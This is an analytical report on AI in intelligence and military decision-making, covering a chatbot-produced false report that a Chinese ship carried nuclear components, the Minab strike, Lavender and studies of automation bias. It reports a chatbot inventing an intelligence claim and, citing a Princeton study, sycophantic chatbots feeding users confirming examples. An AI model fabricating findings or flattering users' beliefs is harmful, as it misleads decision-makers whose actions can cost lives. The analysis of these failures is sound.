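In January 2025 Julian Barnes of the New York Times reported that the CIA had built a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Mulchandani discussed the tool on the record. The agency has not published evidence of how closely the virtual versions match the real leaders.

An analyst could use such a chatbot much as a lawyer uses a colleague who plays the opposing side. If the virtual president objects to a proposed treaty on grounds the analyst had not considered, she can look for evidence that the real president shares the objection. The chatbot's answer can be useful in this way even if it is false. But if she reports it as a finding about the president's intentions, she is passing on an unverifiable claim.

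Leaders' public words are also a poor guide to what they privately think. A chatbot trained on Soviet speeches in 1984 would have talked about the danger of war, but its answers would not have shown whether Soviet leaders meant what they said.

Engineers could test a chatbot that imitates a leader by withholding information from after a certain date, asking what the leader will do next, and comparing the answers with what he did. But one leader makes few major decisions, so the test would produce few results. The underlying language model's training data may also describe those decisions, in which case the chatbot would be recalling them instead of predicting them.

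### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The American armed forces are adopting AI on a much larger scale. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the memo announcing it promised to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at all levels of classification. The plan covers battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). It also includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster.

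Much of the technology comes from commercial companies. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal in February for the military to use SpaceXAI's Grok model, and agreements with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon in May. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, analysts using classified chatbots should expect roughly the same kinds of mistakes that the public gets from ordinary ones.

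Anthropic, another supplier, tried to restrict the use of its models for lethal strikes and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by classifying the company as a supply chain risk. But the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran using Anthropic's tools within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them. Commanders were evidently unable or unwilling to give up the tools at short notice.

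The best public evidence on how the Pentagon supervises such projects comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In a report of 14 October 2026, the GAO examined ten of more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. It compared them with the six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo, which include verification and continuous monitoring.

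KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the tenets could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

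Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the other 290 or so, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most teams had also taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a formal instruction, so a team that departs from it breaks no rule. Still, the officials were describing their own projects and had little reason to make them sound worse than they were.

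### Why officials want to rely on machines

Officials most often mention that spies, satellites and intercepts produce more information than people can read. Ellis said AI would speed up getting through it. Fortune (2024) describes an early example, the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2019 operation Sable Spear, in which the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence for potential criminal cases. Brian Drake, who coordinated the project, said "You wouldn't be able to do that without artificial intelligence."

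The KGB told the Politburo much the same about VRYAN, so the Politburo had no estimate of its own to compare with the model's. Sable Spear was safer because an investigator could open the documents behind any summary.

Rhombus Power also claims that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence that events the company rates at 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time. Checking that would require a list of all the events to which it gave that figure, including those that never happened. American officials were not relying on this forecast alone. In early November 2021, less than four months before the invasion, the CIA's director was in Moscow to warn the Kremlin against it.

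Pentagon officials put more weight on speed, because AI can help commanders decide sooner which targets to strike and where to send their forces. Whether faster analysis is better depends on what people do with the time they save. Suppose an analyst spends six hours reading and two hours writing one report a day, and a chatbot reduces the writing to a few minutes. She could spend the extra time checking her sources, but if her manager expects three reports a day, she will have less than three hours for each. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and one source said it lets people reach bad ideas faster.

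Rivalry with China makes it harder to slow down. Ellis called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian relay of CNN's reporting, gives the military version of the argument, that in a war an opponent with better AI might always be one step ahead. This is a good reason to adopt tools that work but a much weaker reason to skip checks on their output, since a country gains nothing by acting on a false report first. The argument for skipping checks is strongest where a check would take longer than the opponent needs to attack.

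### The false report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had produced the claim, which was false. CNN revealed this on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

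The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (material from intercepted communications) in government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

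The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it, and called the operation off. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating this kind of finished document as reliable.

Everything the public knows about these events comes from CNN's unnamed sources, and some details have more support than others. *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a summary in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, reports how many sources support each detail.

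| Detail | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military prepared to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were getting ready to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One source |
| AI tools have made similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One source |

Ynetnews attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, which shows how easily a claim gains support as people repeat it. Many outlets carried the story, but they all took it from CNN, so their reports do not corroborate it.

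#### Where the provenance was lost

The manifest intelligence had a known origin when the analyst received it. Information about that origin was first lost when the chatbot combined the intelligence with other material. The chatbot's answer was a new claim about the cargo, and unless it also listed the records it had used, the analyst could not tell which, if any, supported the claim.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture of open and secret sources, which would mean he at least knew which records had gone in. In most accounts, the system found the records itself, so he may not have known which ones it used.

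The second loss was more serious for everyone else. Until the analyst asked AI to write up the result, at least one person knew that the identification came from a chatbot. The standard format hid this from readers, who would naturally assume from the familiar layout that an analyst had weighed the sources and made the judgement himself. One sentence in the document explaining that a language model had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked its answer against the manifest would probably have stopped the operation much earlier.

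Nicholas Clark, a retired colonel who served as an intelligence officer with special operations units, had warned about this sort of reliance a year earlier in *The Dangers of Overreliance on Generative AI in the CT Fight* (Clark, 2025). He explains that a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In his example, the model gives about 85 per cent to "dog", 5 per cent to "cat" and 3 per cent to "boy", but the user sees only "dog".

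A model can make a similar mistake about cargo. Vacuum pumps, for instance, are used in both uranium enrichment and food packing. A model might write a confident paragraph about enrichment without mentioning food packing. Even the hidden percentages would not help the reader much, because they measure how well a word fits the text, not how likely the ship is to be carrying the goods. Nobody outside the government knows whether the chatbot made this kind of mistake or invented something.

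People could still read the records behind the claim. *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, from the Argentine news outlet Perfil, reports that the officials found the error by going back to the original data. The chatbot's inference was opaque, but somebody could have checked the claim at any time before the aircraft took off, so the people involved deferred to a machine when they had an alternative.

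In the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, procedures required officers to contact the radar stations. CNN did not report why anyone rechecked the ship report. If a rule required it, the safeguard worked, though dangerously late, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report may go undetected. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common rules for verifying the output, which makes it somewhat more likely that someone caught the error by luck.

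#### What remains unknown, and what has happened since

The ship's name, the date, the actual cargo and the chatbot are unknown. CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP.

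One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship does not always lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The case also shows that intelligence services could make this mistake without using a chatbot. But in 1993 the two governments had weeks to argue about the accusation, and nobody was at war with Iran.

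Two days after CNN's story, news broke that three senior Senate Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for investigations. They wanted Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) unrestricted access to the case and to any similar failures not yet public. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their complaint that agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

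The senators sit on committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but their letter cites only public reports, so it does not confirm that the episode happened. No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry since.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The senators also asked about an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a death toll of more than 150, and other reports put it near 200. Many people at first suspected that AI was responsible, because the military had used it heavily in the campaign. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that in the first 24 hours, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

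The evidence so far points to old data and human failures. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, which did not show the school. Investigators also reportedly found that an analyst had written a note identifying the building as a school, but that the relevant systems were not connected and the strike's planners missed it. The Decoder's account focuses on the missed note.

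CNN's version is harsher on the commanders. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relays CNN's finding that the command had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. Better connections between databases might prevent someone from missing a note, but they would not stop a command from ignoring a warning.

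Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame humans. The senators wrote of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be accurate. If a program takes a building from an old database and puts it on a target list, the error comes from the database, which a person should have updated. But the program can pass on such errors much faster than people can catch them. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so checking each one carefully would take many trained people working at once.

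The military may not have had the people to verify its intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first large AI project, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to do so. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

In Minab, the correct information reportedly existed in a form that anyone could read. A chatbot that could search every database might have found the note, but only if somebody had asked about the building. This possibility is why agencies want to connect their systems, and it counts in favour of the tools that produced the false ship report.

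### Israel's Lavender system

Even when a person reviews each output, the review may be too short to be useful. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known militants, including their patterns of communication, and looked for similar characteristics in the rest of the population. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

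Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers use the list widely, without requiring them to examine the data behind each name. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks, whereas spending an hour on each name would have taken twenty people about a year.

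A check of this kind catches the error when the system mistakes a woman for a male militant, but not when it mistakes a man for a militant because he shares a militant's name or has bought a militant's old phone. The officers said that Lavender made both of these mistakes about men.

If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. If that rate came from a sample of 300, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 13 per cent, or about 2,500 to 5,000 people. The rate would also apply only to the cutoff score the army was using at the time, and the officers said that the cutoff changed. Lowering it produces more targets and presumably a larger share of mistakes.

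The staff who checked the sample also had no ground truth, so they relied on their own reading of the intelligence files to decide which identifications were correct. One source said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in the training data. If the staff shared that loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

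The Israeli army rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

The denial fits poorly with a lecture that an Israeli intelligence officer, identified as Colonel Yoav, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The Guardian reported in 2024 that he had described a machine-learning tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known Hamas members, and had said it was used in Gaza in 2021. He also said that people make the decisions. The lecture makes it likely that the army had a tool of this general kind, but it does not confirm the figures of 20 seconds or 10 per cent, which come from the unnamed officers.

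Later work has not settled Lavender's error rate. Human Rights Watch examined the Israeli military's digital tools in September 2024 and concluded that they appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it had no access to Lavender. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when the Gaza health ministry had counted around 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. Even accurate figures would not measure Lavender's error rate, because a bomb aimed at a correctly identified militant can also kill his family and neighbours.

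### The claim that Palantir's software drove the IAEA's findings on Iran

People can also overstate a machine's role in a decision. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Some commentators then claimed that software from the American company Palantir had driven the agency's findings by predicting suspicious activity from large amounts of data.

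The claim has some basis in fact. In 2018, the IAEA completed MOSAIC, a large modernisation of its safeguards software, and Bloomberg reported that Palantir had supplied some of the technology. An agency that reviews satellite images, trade records and reports from governments could use such a tool to decide where to look.

But the IAEA's own documents give other grounds for the findings. The director general's report of 31 May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, concerns nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to declare, mostly from the early 2000s or before. Inspectors took environmental samples at two of the sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, in 2019 and 2020, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples. Iran gave no explanation that the agency considered technically credible. A companion report put Iran's stock of uranium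 enriched to 60 per cent at 408.6 kilograms, an estimate based on the agency's accounting for nuclear material, not on a prediction of Iran's behaviour.

Neither report attributes a finding to Palantir or to an algorithm, and the claim that the software drove the findings is unsupported. The documents also contradict the claim that a computer had raised an alarm about a new weapons programme. The agency wrote that it had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear programme in Iran. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, repeated after the Israeli attack that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

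The IAEA keeps its internal evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that software helped its staff choose sites or sort documents. That possibility matters most for Lavisan-Shian, where the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal in 2003. Iran had razed the site, and the agency saw no value in taking samples there, so this conclusion depends more on documents and inference than the agency's conclusions about Turquzabad and Varamin do.

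## What makes people accept or reject a machine's judgement?

People can trust a machine's judgement too much, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is more accurate than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, partly because the system misidentified the planes and its crews normally relied on its automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending towards them.

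Following a machine is a mistake only if the machine is wrong, and even then it is evidence of bias only if the person had some way to notice the error. An experiment has to establish both conditions before it can measure a tendency to accept or reject a machine's judgement, and several well-known results establish only one.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In the largest experiment in a national security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. They ran the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the AI in it was an imaginary algorithm that did one job.

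Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each plane was their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which parts of the plane were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its opinion was right.

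In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

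The differences are small, and the statistical models explain no more than about 2 per cent of the variation in who changed their answers. The top of the curve also depends on few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers on an AI's advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect practice scores.

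These rates also combine good and bad decisions. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is a better measure of judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, it rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, which suggests that knowledge of AI helped them choose which advice to follow.

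### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, it used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

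| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 3.9 per cent figure understates how readily the cadets followed wrong advice, because it includes rounds in which the AI was right. A commander who wants to know what will happen when the system fails should use the 8.3 per cent figure. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

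The figures in the last row are probably misleading in suggesting that both groups were strongly averse to algorithms. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds. About 44 per cent of these had an AI adviser, and half of those, roughly 519, were easier. Kahn and colleagues calculated their percentages from 516 rounds, so they appear to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right would then count as rejecting correct advice because he kept his answer. The researchers also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias therefore has little support.

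The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, and five practice rounds are too few to adjust precisely for this difference. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public participants came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, before most people had seen a chatbot make things up.

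Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally accurate. It would also make an officer vulnerable to a contractor who exaggerates how much a product has been tested.

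### Senior British officials

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied officials closer than cadets to the level of those who advise ministers. They did the research for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, commissioned it. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts and other officials individually or in groups. In January 2024, they also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government responded to a fictional threat to an election, using invented outputs from a machine-learning classifier.

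The officials examined the AI outputs much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could read. They were willing to start an investigation based on an AI output, but not to take high-stakes action on it alone.

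The distinction between events and causes is sensible, because a classifier that spots coordinated fake accounts can build a track record, but it is much harder to find past cases in which everyone agrees why a foreign government acted.

Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. An official who wants to look responsible in front of colleagues will ask for corroboration, even if she wouldn't at her desk on a busy evening. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same claims from a human source. Because the outputs were invented, it could not show whether the officials' caution would have led to better decisions. The exercise is good evidence of what senior officials think they should do.

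### Advice that fits what people already believe

In "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether officials follow algorithms blindly or only when the advice matches their existing beliefs, which is called selective adherence. Participants in the Netherlands made decisions about teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they had. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

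In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

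The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public.

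*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This preference gives them some protection against a faulty system, but it also makes it harder for a good system to correct their mistaken intuitions.

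Selective adherence can lead the same person to make both kinds of mistake. Suppose an analyst answers 100 yes-or-no questions. Her first answer is right on 60 of them, the machine is right on 80, and their errors are independent. If she accepts the machine's output only when it agrees with her, the results are as follows.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 48, accepts | 12, rejects |
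| Analyst wrong at first | 32, rejects | 8, accepts |

She accepts 8 wrong outputs and rejects 32 right ones, and her score stays at 60 because she never changes her mind. The machine has made her more confident but no more accurate. She could do much better by investigating the 44 disagreements, since the machine is right in 32 of them. Soviet leaders who already feared an American attack would have had the same problem if VRYAN's scores merely confirmed their fears.

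### Experiments with chatbots

The machines in the studies above gave a prediction or a label, whereas users can ask a chatbot almost anything and get an answer in fluent prose. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a paper from the Wharton business school, tested how people use a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles. Its three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total.

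The researchers adapted a well-known test in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. A typical question of this kind is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 parts if five machines take five minutes to make five. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

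Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. It was stronger among people who trusted AI more, and weaker among those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a measure of reasoning ability.

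The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time. This fits with a fall of only 15 points, because people did not always consult the chatbot and would have got many of the puzzles wrong without it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* goes further, saying that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The rise in confidence suggests instead that most participants had not noticed the mistake.

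Whether access to such a chatbot helps on average depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability p, average accuracy changes by 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 0.375. On these puzzles, even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could therefore improve people's average accuracy. But the puzzles mislead most people, which left a lot of room for improvement. If an expert gained 5 points from a correct chatbot and lost 30 to a faulty one, the chatbot would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time to avoid lowering the expert's average accuracy. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is wrong for decisions where a mistake could start a war.

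The experiments show that people often adopt an answer from a convenient source without checking it. They would also do this with an answer from a confident colleague, and the abstract describes no comparison with one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work as evidence that AI has become a third mode of human thought alongside intuition and deliberation, but the results don't require such a large claim.

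A chatbot can also mislead people without giving a wrong answer. "A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI" (February 2026), by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University, tested this with a version of a classic puzzle in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and try to discover the rule behind them. The 557 participants could get more examples from an AI. Those using an ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using one told to flatter them, while those who received random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often. The researchers, quoted by Defense One, say the chatbot's default behaviour had the effect of confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

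Suppose the true rule is any three rising numbers, but the user suspects it is even numbers that rise by two. The chatbot offers 8, 10 and 12 as an example because it fits the user's idea. If only one in ten random examples of the true rule would fit that idea, a user who assumes the example is random should multiply the odds in favour of the idea by ten. After three such examples, the odds have risen a thousandfold, though the idea is false and every example was valid. The user's mistake is to treat examples chosen to fit the idea as a random sample.

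An analyst could easily do this with real documents. If she tells a chatbot that she suspects a factory makes missiles and asks for relevant reports, it may find three about night shifts, guards and deliveries of steel. All three could be accurate but fit a tractor plant too, and checking that the reports exist would not reveal this.

### Why people reject accurate machines

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments with much simpler systems. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants would do in a business degree, and let them bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model work were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in the model faster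 than in a person who made the same mistakes.

People may prefer a machine's judgement before they have seen it make errors. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019) that ordinary people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. But professionals who worked on national security for the US government gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. An agency that worries only about automation bias could lead its experts to discount useful advice even more.

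People are better at telling good outputs from bad ones when they have information that the machine lacks. The clearest example is in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used a statistical risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than correct scores, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could consult family records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. A decision-maker who receives only a machine's conclusion about an adversary has no such information to check it against.

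#### Time, workload and stakes

Time pressure tends to make people rely on machines more, according to earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, however, the chatbot protected people from the mistakes they would otherwise have made in a hurry when it was right, but reduced their accuracy when it was wrong, whether or not they were short of time.

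A heavy workload makes it harder to notice what a machine has missed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events. The aid was a simple alerting system, but an analyst who relies on AI to pick out important messages is in a similar position. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such mistakes, because their participants could only respond to advice.

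A reliable machine can make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still be safer, because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and its users catch 2, while another makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its users catch 60. The first leaves 8 errors uncaught and the second leaves 40. But an adversary may learn what causes those 8 errors and use it at the moment of an attack.

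The evidence on whether higher stakes make people warier of algorithms is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that they do, and the British officials' behaviour fits this. But nobody's life depended on any of these experiments, and the cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade just for taking part. The stakes were very high in both the NORAD false alarms and the decision to prepare to board a Chinese ship, yet people reacted quite differently in the two cases.

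### What reduces over-reliance

#### Training and practice

The West Point results are encouraging but cannot show that training works. In an influential 2010 review based mostly on aviation and other older automation, however, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The two findings may be compatible, since the cadets still followed some wrong advice, and years at a military academy are very different from a short warning before an experiment.

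The content of training probably matters. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, engineering students who experienced failures of an automated system during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. Experiencing the failures reduced their complacency but did not eliminate it. Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings on AI for decision-makers, with optional expert briefings before important meetings, but they did not test whether either kind of briefing would change decisions.

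#### Making people judge first

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice in "To Trust or to Think" (2021). In one design, participants had to make their own decision before they could see the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but they did not eliminate it. Participants liked the more effective designs least, and people who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most.

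Horowitz and Kahn's participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. Answering first does leave a record of what a person thought, so a supervisor can see when a machine changed that person's mind. It may also make people cling to wrong answers, which would reduce automation bias somewhat but increase algorithm aversion.

#### Incentives, feedback and accountability

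In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. This improved participants' performance and may have weakened cognitive surrender somewhat, but a faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy. Intelligence analysts would struggle to get the same help, since they may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right, if they ever do.

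In earlier laboratory work, including a simulated flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, people showed less automation bias when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Making them answerable for a different goal, such as a quick response, did not help in the same way, so managers who judge staff by the number of reports they file may not reduce the bias.

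#### Showing uncertainty

If a system shows when it is unsure, users can focus their scrutiny on the doubtful cases. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) review the evidence in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In one study, an assistant highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each answer, and the experts reviewed more of the contentious cases. In another, people who had been warned about a system's uncertainty lost less trust in it after it failed, so showing uncertainty may also reduce algorithm aversion.

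The results for intelligence analysts are less promising. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2025 study by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues that compared verbal expressions of probability with visual ones. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words, but they interpreted every format inconsistently. Dreslin and Baweja planned interviews to find out how analysts use uncertainty information from AI models, but had not conducted them when they published. Even a format that everyone understood would help only if the system's stated uncertainty matched how often it was wrong.

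#### Letting people adjust the output

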